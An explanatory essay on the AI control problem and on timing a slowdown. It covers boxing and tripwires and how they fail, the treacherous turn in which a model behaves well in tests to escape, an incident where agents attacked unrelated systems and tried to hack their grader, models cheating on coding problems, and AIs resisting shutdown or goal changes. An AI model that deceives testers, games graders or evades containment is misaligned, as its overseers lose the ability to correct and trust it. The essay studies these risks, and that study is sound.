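# Solving the Control Problem Before Superintelligence: The Case for Coordinated Timing and Why It Is Hard

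## What the control problem is and where the call to solve it first came from

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend and does not harm them. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. No such machine exists. In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that people have to solve the control problem before anyone builds one, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop its makers from replacing it or changing those goals.

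### Superintelligence, control and alignment

A superintelligence differs in breadth from the many machines that already beat people at single tasks. Bostrom writes that the chess program Deep Fritz does not count because it is skilled only at chess. Bostrom (2003) had explained earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that corporations and the scientific community do not count either. They can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to be one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. The definition does not specify what the machine runs on or whether it is conscious.

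In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ from its own. Anyone who pays for a superintelligence has an ordinary principal–agent problem with the engineers, and can handle it with background checks, audits and careful record-keeping. The project then has a second such problem with the machine itself, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He thinks the usual remedies fail here. Employers judge people largely by their record, but a machine capable of strategic planning could behave well in tests in order to get out of the laboratory.

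Alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is only one way of solving the control problem. A machine with hostile goals would be under control, though not aligned, if it had no means of acting on them. An aligned machine would not need such restrictions, as long as its makers were right that it was aligned.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

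Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes the goals that its behaviour serves.

A box is the clearest example of capability control. The makers run the system on a computer with no network connection or robotic arms, and let it communicate only by typed text with a human gatekeeper. Bostrom worries about gaps nobody has thought of. For example, a machine without a transmitter might still produce radio waves by moving electrons around its own circuits in particular patterns. A metal cage would block those, but the need for one is easy to miss, and there may be other gaps like it. A superintelligence might also persuade the gatekeeper to release it. The makers could restrict it to answering yes or no, but tighter restrictions make the machine less useful, and a perfectly isolated one would have no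 effect on the world at all.

The same family includes running the system on slow hardware, installing tripwires that shut it down when they detect signs of dangerous activity, and offering it incentives. In Bostrom's numerical example of an incentive scheme, the makers build a system that values certain secret strings of digits for their own sake, and hand out these tokens one at a time as long as it cooperates. The first token provides 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever have, the next provides 99% of what remains, and so on. If the system expects at least a 2% chance of losing the next token by rebelling, and less than 1% by obeying, it obeys. Rebelling would add more than a percentage point to the risk of losing a token worth 99% of all the satisfaction still available. It would gain the system almost nothing in return, because an obedient system collects nearly all of the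 last 1% from later tokens anyway. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumptions are doubtful. The system may not trust its operators to keep handing out tokens, or may judge that it can seize them. The operators also have to be able to tell whether the system's work is good for them, which is much of what they wanted its help with.

The simplest example of motivation selection is a written rule. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. This rule fails as an instruction to a machine. Almost any action slightly changes the probability that someone somewhere comes to harm, so a robot that had to minimise that probability would never do anything else. The rule also leaves "harm" undefined and leaves unclear how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many.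 Courts interpret vague laws using common sense, which programmers have not yet managed to write down.

Bostrom therefore looks for alternatives to a written rule. One is to give the system modest goals, such as answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. Another is to have it work out what people would want if they had thought about it long and hard, and pursue that. A third is to start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human's, and increase its intelligence, but this doesn't help a company building an AI system from scratch.

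The two families can work together, and Bostrom recommends containment as an extra layer of protection, but he does not expect it to suffice. In Betz's (2017) step-by-step map of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the conclusion is that only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover by the machine, because a superintelligence will probably see ways of acting on the world that its guards do not. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give a further reason that does not depend on how clever the machine is. If one team has built and confined such a system, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful. Containing one machine therefore gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

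### From the last invention to the owl

The idea that a machine might surpass its makers is almost as old as the computer. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, set out the classic version in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

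The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that writers who quote Good's sentence usually drop its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good saw the control problem, but he put the steps in the opposite order from Bostrom's. He wanted the machine built soon, because he thought human survival depended on it, and he hoped to learn from it how to control it. This hope is circular, since a machine that can be trusted to give honest advice about its own restraint is already largely under control. Good later lost confidence in the plan. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that the word "survival" in his opening claim should probably be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines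 from taking over.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also argued that people should build superintelligence "as soon as possible", though with great care. He reasoned that a superintelligence could protect them from weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive the dangers of both. The paper contains the example that made the control problem famous, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. A well-meaning team could cause this by making a mistake about the goal. Bostrom's remedy was to give the machine a friendly top goal from the start. He expected that goal to last, because an agent that cares about people has no reason to turn itself into one that does not.

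Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing disaster and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Developing superintelligence first is therefore safer if its risk stays at 20% however long people wait. But the case for speed depends on how much preparation can reduce that risk. If work done during the wait lowers it to 10%, the chance of surviving both rises to 81% and the total risk falls to 19%, which makes waiting slightly safer.

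By 2014 Bostrom had made preparation central, writing that a method of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent and has to work in the very first system to get that far. He opened his book with a fable, which his publisher also released separately as Bostrom (2014), *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, decides that an owl would make life easier and sets out to find an egg or an abandoned owlet. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. An elder replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. The flock flies off, leaving two or three birds who try to work out how to tame an owl. They soon find that the elder was right about the difficulty, especially with no owl to practise on. The story ends before anyone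 returns, and Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

It is hard to test a method of control on a machine that nobody has built. Bostrom conceded in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript), that some parts of the solution may have to wait until the machine's design is known. But he held that every part solved in advance improves the odds.

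### Capability research, safety research and recursive self-improvement

In the same talk, Bostrom separated two challenges. Making a superintelligence is very hard, and making a safe one is harder, because it involves everything the first task does and something more. The risk is that somebody makes a superintelligence without solving the additional problem of making it safe. These two kinds of work are now called capability research and safety research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. It includes work on larger training runs, better learning methods, and models that can work for longer without help. Safety research, which includes work on alignment, makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed some of its open questions, including how a machine can keep its goals when its understanding of the world changes, and how it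 can infer a consistent set of aims from people who behave inconsistently. At that time they could name two institutes that worked directly on the problem, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford.

The boundary is not always clear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and certainly makes it more useful and easier to sell.

In recursive self-improvement, the process Good described, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. This matters for the order of work because it could shorten the time left for safety research without anyone deciding to speed up. If the first AI-built generation takes 12 months to produce and each new generation works twice as fast as the one before, the next takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and the whole series fits inside 24 months, however many generations follow. But if each improvement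 is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion. Which of these is closer to the truth is an empirical question.

Some evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark (2026) use a stricter definition, under which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. "We are not there yet", they wrote in June, but they report that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. A Claude model from early 2025 could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and another Claude model a year later could manage 12-hour tasks. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code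 volume is a crude measure of progress, so this does not mean that research goes eight times as fast.

### The position in December 2026

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Stan (2026) puts the share at Anthropic at 80% in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. The models also do a growing part of the research, and Favaro and Clark report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Alignment has not kept up, and today's models are imperfectly aligned. Amodei wants the law to require outside tests of whether people could lose control of them. Anthropic has also asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin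 recursive self-improvement*.

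## Deciding whether control must be solved first

Preparing for a slowdown is worthwhile only if safety research needs more time than it would otherwise get. People who think it does usually start from Bostrom's 2014 argument, but he argued only that the control problem must be solved by the time a superintelligence exists. Whether that requires holding back capability research is a separate question.

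### Bostrom's argument in steps

Bostrom's book does not present the argument as a list. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody could stop it.
2. Most of the goals it might have would lead it to resist correction.
3. People could therefore not undo a failure.
4. So the makers of a superintelligence need a working method of control when they launch it.

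The case for the first premise is that machines could become much more capable than people. In the Amara transcript of his 2015 talk, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times a second. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that once the software exists, copies could spread across all suitable hardware and soon outnumber people. Neither point shows that one system would get ahead of all the others, which the strongest version of the premise requires.

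Two claims support the second premise: that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, concludes that most final goals would destroy humanity if a machine were capable enough to achieve them fully. But developers do not pick goals at random, so the number of possible bad goals is a weak guide to what will happen. Some of Bostrom's examples are therefore goals that somebody might well choose, such as making people smile. In his example, a weak machine with this goal does amusing things, while a superintelligent one takes control of the world and puts electrodes in people's faces.

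The third premise needs a reason why engineers could not learn from failures here, as they normally do. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, calls this reason the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, a machine behaves well in tests to get out of the laboratory, then acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. The turn can also happen without a long-term plan. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might give good answers and earn money for years, until it works out that it could stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly.

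The conclusion requires only that a working method of control exist at launch. Capability research could go ahead at full speed and still satisfy it, if somebody found a method the week before. To conclude that control should come first, Bostrom needs a further premise, which can be called the priority premise: no working method will exist at launch unless people put control ahead of capability. He did not infer that AI research should stop. In the 2014 interview he called that question "somewhat idle", because he saw no prospect of research stopping.

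### Can people simply expect a solution?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) rejects the premise that the control problem must be solved first. He accepts that nobody has solved it, but thinks people can rationally expect to solve it. He reads Bostrom as asking for a delay in AI research, and replies that this would also delay the solution.

His argument depends on a distinction between two types of unsolved technical problem. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Perhaps nobody then knew how to build a battery that would last 600 kilometres, but designers knew roughly where the answer would come from and mostly had to continue their existing kind of work. An urban planner could reasonably choose sites for charging stations assuming that ranges would grow. Building faster computers is the same type of problem. Bringing a live Tyrannosaurus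 from the Cretaceous to the present is an example of the second type. Time travel may not violate any law of physics, but no existing trend leads towards it, so it would be odd to start building cages in preparation for the animal's arrival.

Agar puts control in the same category as batteries. He points out that machines have learned to represent the world much faster than to act in it. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such machines "clumsy agents" and expects them to become less clumsy gradually. A clumsy agent with a bad goal would reveal it. For example, a medical computer with the goal of giving people cancer would need to foresee how they would react when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its programmers would notice, correct it and try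 again. Agar compares them to parents raising a child, with the advantage that programmers can rewrite the code. He concedes that a superintelligence set on human extinction would be very hard to stop. But he denies that Bostrom has shown that AI research is likely to produce one, so his argument also counts against the second premise.

He was right that AI would gain the ability to act gradually. AI models have handled longer and longer tasks on their own, and developers have had many chances to see them misbehave along the way. But he thought the models would be easier to correct than they are. Today's models learn their behaviour in training, so an engineer can't fix a bad goal by rewriting a line of code. Engineers instead train the model further and then check whether it behaves better.

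The comparison with batteries fails at that check. Kilometres per charge is a clear measure of progress, and a test drive measures what drivers care about. Safety researchers can count how often a model misbehaves, but the count falls whether the model's goals improve or the model gets better at hiding them. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment may well be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have little evidence to rule this out. People can still expect to solve a problem of that size, so he and Agar could both be right. But Apollo took years and a great deal of money, and people can expect a problem to be solved eventually without expecting it to be solved by a given date.

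Suppose that researchers are certain to solve the control problem within 20 years, that the solution is equally likely to come in any of those years, and that a superintelligence arrives after 10. It is then fully rational to expect a solution, but the chance of having it in time is only 50%. A method of control that comes late may be useless, unlike a late battery, which is only an inconvenience. If developers delay the superintelligence by five years while safety research continues at the same rate, the chance rises to 75%. Agar would reply that safety research would slow down too, because it depends on progress in AI. In that case a five-year pause would also delay the solution by five years, and the chance would remain 50%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety researchers can do with existing AI systems.

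Agar also argues that some risk is worth taking. He describes the added risk of extinction as a rise from zero to low, and he expects AI to help with cancer, climate change and poverty. He notes that people go jogging even though a run briefly raises their chance of a heart attack. But a jogger chooses to risk only their own life, while a developer of superintelligence risks the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. The comparison also depends on how low the risk is, since a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might be worth taking but a one-in-ten chance would not.

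### Whether there is anything to study yet

A second objection to the priority premise is that putting control first achieves little if the systems researchers need to study do not exist. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable who stay behind to learn how to tame an owl have the same difficulty, because they have no owl to practise on.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in training the largest models "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and they were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks that if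 slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

One event in particular changed Amodei's mind. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Researchers could not have observed this kind of failure in the models of 2023.

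Amodei is not a neutral judge of a pause in 2023, since his own company would have had to stop too. Some useful work did not need better models. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed questions such as how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and how governments and companies could move money from dangerous technologies to protective ones. They saw reason to start early because commercial incentives favour speed over safety, and scientific curiosity can too. They quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as saying that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Laws, treaties and inspection methods also take years to work out. People could have started on all of this during a pause in 2023.

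It is less clear that they would have done so. Bostrom's book contains an argument for starting AI research early, which Betz reconstructs. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only when it takes superintelligence seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has more primitive technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time for preparation. Amodei's history fits the first part of this argument. He had warned about the risks for years, but he became convinced only in 2026, after seeing what the models could do, that the industry had to slow down.

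The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length. Suppose that launching a superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a year of research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk if the available models are unsuitable, but half if they are suitable. A two-year pause would then lower the risk to about 18% with unsuitable models and to 5% with suitable ones. These figures are invented, but they show why someone could oppose a pause in 2023 and support one in 2026 without contradiction. Bostrom's 2026 timing models cover the question in more detail. Waiting for better models works only if people recognise the right moment and can still slow down when it comes.

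Amodei's analogy also raises a problem for his own view. If the models of 2023 were so different from those of 2026 that researchers could learn little about the later models from them, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and a superintelligence.

### Learning along the way

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects each generation of models to be similar enough to the next for researchers to learn from it. Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, argues that capabilities have grown continuously and that different skills will pass the human level at different times. He expects many intermediate models between one that leaks somebody's private data and one that could kill everyone. Researchers can see which alignment methods keep working as the models grow, and people will have increasingly capable AI to help with research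 and defence. This is an objection to the third premise. Barak accepts that some failure might be impossible to undo, but he expects many smaller failures first, "growing in magnitude", that people can learn from.

He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement divide AI development into the period before an AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and the period after, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Researchers can run as many tests as they like in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town.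 Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

The argument is now known as the problem of the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky (2022) had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that at least some parts of a system's design will have to rest on a theory of how minds work that is right the first time. Yudkowsky told Barak that gradual progress doesn't change this, because however smooth the transition is, AI still moves from a period when people can learn from their failures to one when they can't.

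Engineers sometimes, but not always, get a new thing right at the first attempt. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example of success. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), he points out that an attempt can be critical without being dangerous. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost never does. Success depends on whether people can learn enough in safer conditions that resemble the dangerous ones. The moon landing worked because engineers could do this.

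With AI, the answer depends on how often a misaligned model would pass the tests. Suppose one model in five is misaligned and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model passes one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 20% to about 2%. If it can recognise the tests and passes nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. More tests of the same kind will not help much if the model can recognise all of them.

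Barak doubts that models will become skilled at hiding their aims before researchers notice. A model would have to conceal its aims perfectly while still imperfect at everything else. It would also have to have no aim it could achieve by misbehaving sooner, and accept a later model taking over in its place. He expects some models to be caught because many copies of many models will be in use.

In the discussion below his post, several AI safety researchers explained why they were less confident. Ryan Greenblatt described a case in which models learn to hide their aims well before they can take over. Models might, for example, hide reliably once they reach level 5 on some scale of ability and be able to take over at level 9. Researchers could then reliably find and study scheming models only below level 5, but would need methods that still work at level 9. Another contributor, who had worked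 with Barak on a paper about scheming, expected developers to train models against the misbehaviour they observe. The observed rate would then fall to zero, which would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast for people to see several failed takeovers before a successful one.

A visible failure helps only if people act on it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any warning will be clear, and note that there have already been many, such as Claude models that cheated on coding problems. Barak concedes that people could "explain away" a series of failures and end up in a very bad place. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is the sort of failure he predicted, serious but far from fatal. It persuaded Amodei, though he warns that people can easily dismiss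 it as one company's mistake.

Another answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is to make the first premise false by ensuring that no AI gains a decisive advantage, so that the critical attempt never happens. Carlsmith thinks this is partly feasible and worth working towards. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, perhaps no single system will ever be able to take over the world. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligence, and the defending and attacking systems could then take over if they all cooperated. Developers could try to stop AI systems from communicating secretly, though Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly intelligent ones. Even without communicating, systems could seek power at about the same time, for instance if a war gave them all an opening. If their attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have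 more time to notice each one and recover.

Success at the first critical attempt would not end the danger, because developers would go on to build more powerful systems. If each of ten generations has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60%. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk in the next, it is about 90%. Gradual learning is therefore valuable even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first critical attempt is different, but the first generation would still carry a 5% risk. One participant in a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would cut the likelihood of an AI takeover to about a third. On that estimate, a 30% risk would fall to 10%, a large improvement but not a good reason to go ahead.

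### What each side has to believe

Someone can be unsure of all of Bostrom's premises and still hold that control comes first. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that an AI system or group of systems will be able to take over. If it can, they see a 40% chance that its goals would lead it to try, and if those goals are bad, a 50% chance that tests would fail to reveal this beforehand. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of catastrophe, which is enough to justify a long delay if delay would help. They must therefore also believe that safety researchers can make good use of the extra time with the models they have, and that the researchers will not have enough time without a delay.

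Someone who rejects this order needs much more confidence, but only on one point. They could be nearly certain that people and their defences will always be strong enough to stop any AI, that goals bad enough to cause a takeover are very unlikely, that methods which work on weaker models will also work on a superintelligence, or that researchers will solve the control problem in time without giving it special priority. They could also think superintelligence very dangerous and still oppose a delay, because they believe researchers can learn little more until the next generation of models exists. Amodei believed this about the models of 2023 but doesn't believe it about those of 2026.

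## Working out how long a delay is worth

People who accept that control comes first still have to decide how long to wait for it. During the wait, people will go on dying of diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the safety gained by waiting. He concludes that an early launch is often best, even at risks that sound intolerable, which surprised readers who knew him for urging preparation.

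He reaches this conclusion by counting only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

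(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If x is 96%, a 4% chance of 1,400 years is worth 56 years on average, which is more than 40.

Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. The highest acceptable risk depends on the size of the benefit, and would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

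None of this shows that anyone should accept a 96% risk, because a patient can also wait for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

To add time, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. With his figures, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. The catastrophe probability starts at P₀ and shrinks as safety research advances, so that after a wait of T years it is

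P = P₀ · e^(−kT)

where k measures the speed of safety progress. A person's expected remaining years are then the years they can expect before launch, plus the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400:

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) · (1 − P₀e^(−kT)) · 1/m₁

The best launch date is the one at which a little more waiting would gain as much as it costs. Waiting lowers the catastrophe probability at a rate of kP a year. Its cost is that people die at rate m₀ before launch, which matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the loss is m₀(1 − P). Against this, the year spent waiting is itself a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁. Gain and cost balance when

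kP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

and rearranging gives the catastrophe probability at which to stop waiting:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1. The risk is then falling by about 5 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is only about 1.2 points a year, so waiting is better. The gain and loss balance when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.125, or 19.4%, which takes about 9.5 years. If k is 0.5, the balance point is 4.6% and the wait is about 4.8 years. If k is 0.01, the balance point is 69%. The risk is already below that, so launching at once is better.

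The paper's first appendix contains the same result, solved for the waiting time:

T = (1/k) · ln[P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom writes r for k and t for T. His tables instead express progress as g, the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of research removes, where k = −ln(1 − g). A k of 0.1 means removing 9.5% of the remaining risk each year, and a k of 0.5 means removing 39%. His "50% a year" corresponds to a k of 0.69, not 0.5, and gives a wait of 3.9 years.

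His formula gives the following waits:

| Catastrophe probability now | k = 0.01 (1% a year) | k = 0.1 (9.5% a year) | k = 0.5 (39% a year) | k = 2 (86% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 2 months | 9 months |
| 20% | none | 3 months | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | none | 9.5 years | 4.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 16 years | 6.0 years | 2.2 years |

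Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon done. Very slow progress usually does too, because waiting adds little safety while people keep dying. The longest waits are justified at speeds between these extremes. With a starting risk of 50%, no speed of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years. Waits of several decades require both a very high starting risk and slow progress. If safety research makes no progress at all, the threshold is the same 97% as in the choice between now and never, so people should launch immediately if the risk is below 97% and never if it is above.

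Bostrom's method can favour launching sooner if safety research is failing. The arithmetic is right, but it treats k as fixed, when people can change it by putting more money and talent into safety research. With a starting risk of 50% and k at 0.01, the best launch date gives an expected 700 years of life. That rises to about 900 years with k at 0.1, and about 1,190 with k at 0.5. Choosing the wrong date can also greatly reduce the expected years of life. With k at 0.1, launching after 20 years gives about 810 years, and launching after 50 gives about 430, which is worse than launching today.

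### What changes the answer

Some readers objected that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and one argued that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch best in almost every case. A larger figure does strengthen the case for launching now over never launching, but it barely changes the best launch date. A longer life after launch makes it more important to live until the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds. In the example with a 50% risk and k at 0.1, even an endless life after launch shortens the best wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2. Assuming a small gain in lifespan has a much larger effect. If a superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 20 years.

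Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, the wait in the same example grows from 9.5 years to 11.6. This is because the centuries after launch count for less, while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely good life after launch would leave a wait of 3.4 years. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though the average outcome is the same as not playing. When Bostrom adds a standard measure of this reluctance, the waits get somewhat longer.

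The best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch within weeks, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait 13 years. The sick and the poor also have less to lose, so Bostrom infers that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set an earlier launch date than one that counts everybody's years equally. If people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, the launch should come later, because most of the risk then falls on the young. He rejects that view because he thinks old age is unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which he expects a superintelligence to relieve.

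### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far k has been constant. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not sharply separate from superintelligence, and before they release it widely. He calls the time until then Phase 1. During it, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know what design the final system will have. Phase 2 begins when AGI exists and lasts for as long as developers hold it back. He divides it into four parts:

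- In Phase 2a, lasting weeks or months, researchers can finally examine the real system and use it to help with their work, so progress is very rapid.
- In Phase 2b, lasting about a year, progress is still fast, but the easiest problems are gone.
- In Phase 2c, lasting several years, progress is about as fast as in Phase 1.
- In Phase 2d, which has no end, only slow, fundamental research remains.

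In his scenarios, research reduces the risk by 70% a year in Phase 2a, 25% in 2b, 5% or 10% in 2c, and 2% in 2d. Suppose 2a lasts four months, 2b lasts one year, and the risk is 20% when AGI arrives. The risk falls to 13% by the end of 2a and 10% by the end of 2b. Five more years at 5% would lower it only to 8%, while about 12% of the people alive would die waiting. By the balance rule, the right pause is therefore 16 months. It remains 16 months for any starting risk between about 16% and 63%, because the slowdown in research determines the answer.

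This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A month of delay after AGI exists improves safety more than a month of delay before. In many of his scenarios, even speeding up Phase 1 is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner. In one scenario where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. He adds that company leaders and governments may have more control over a pause at the end than over when AGI becomes possible, which depends on technical difficulty and competition.

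The death rate may also change around that time. If systems close to AGI help people make biological weapons or start wars, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. A medical breakthrough would have the opposite effect. Suppose the rate of age-related decline drops by 90% five years from now, without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than 10 years would at today's death rate, and most people alive now could expect to live to the end of it.

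Slowing down late is better only if developers can safely hold a dangerous system while they study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this, with danger coming both from training a stronger AI and from operating the current one. Its figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, cuts that chance to 15%. Starting the pause later is never better in this scenario, and after about month 17 even a short pause does harm. By then the current system is very dangerous to operate, and there is little future danger left for new knowledge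 to reduce.

Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from weaker models also goes out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9. It leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the start. This weakens the case for "slow to berth" but doesn't refute it, because even Gan's earliest pause comes after AI can do all of a software engineer's work. Together, the two models suggest slowing down late, but before the system is too dangerous to keep running.

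### Letting tests decide

With a fixed launch date, developers can't act on what researchers learn while they wait, so Bostrom also works out a policy that responds to tests. He assumes that when AGI arrives, the developers consider catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. After each result, they update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

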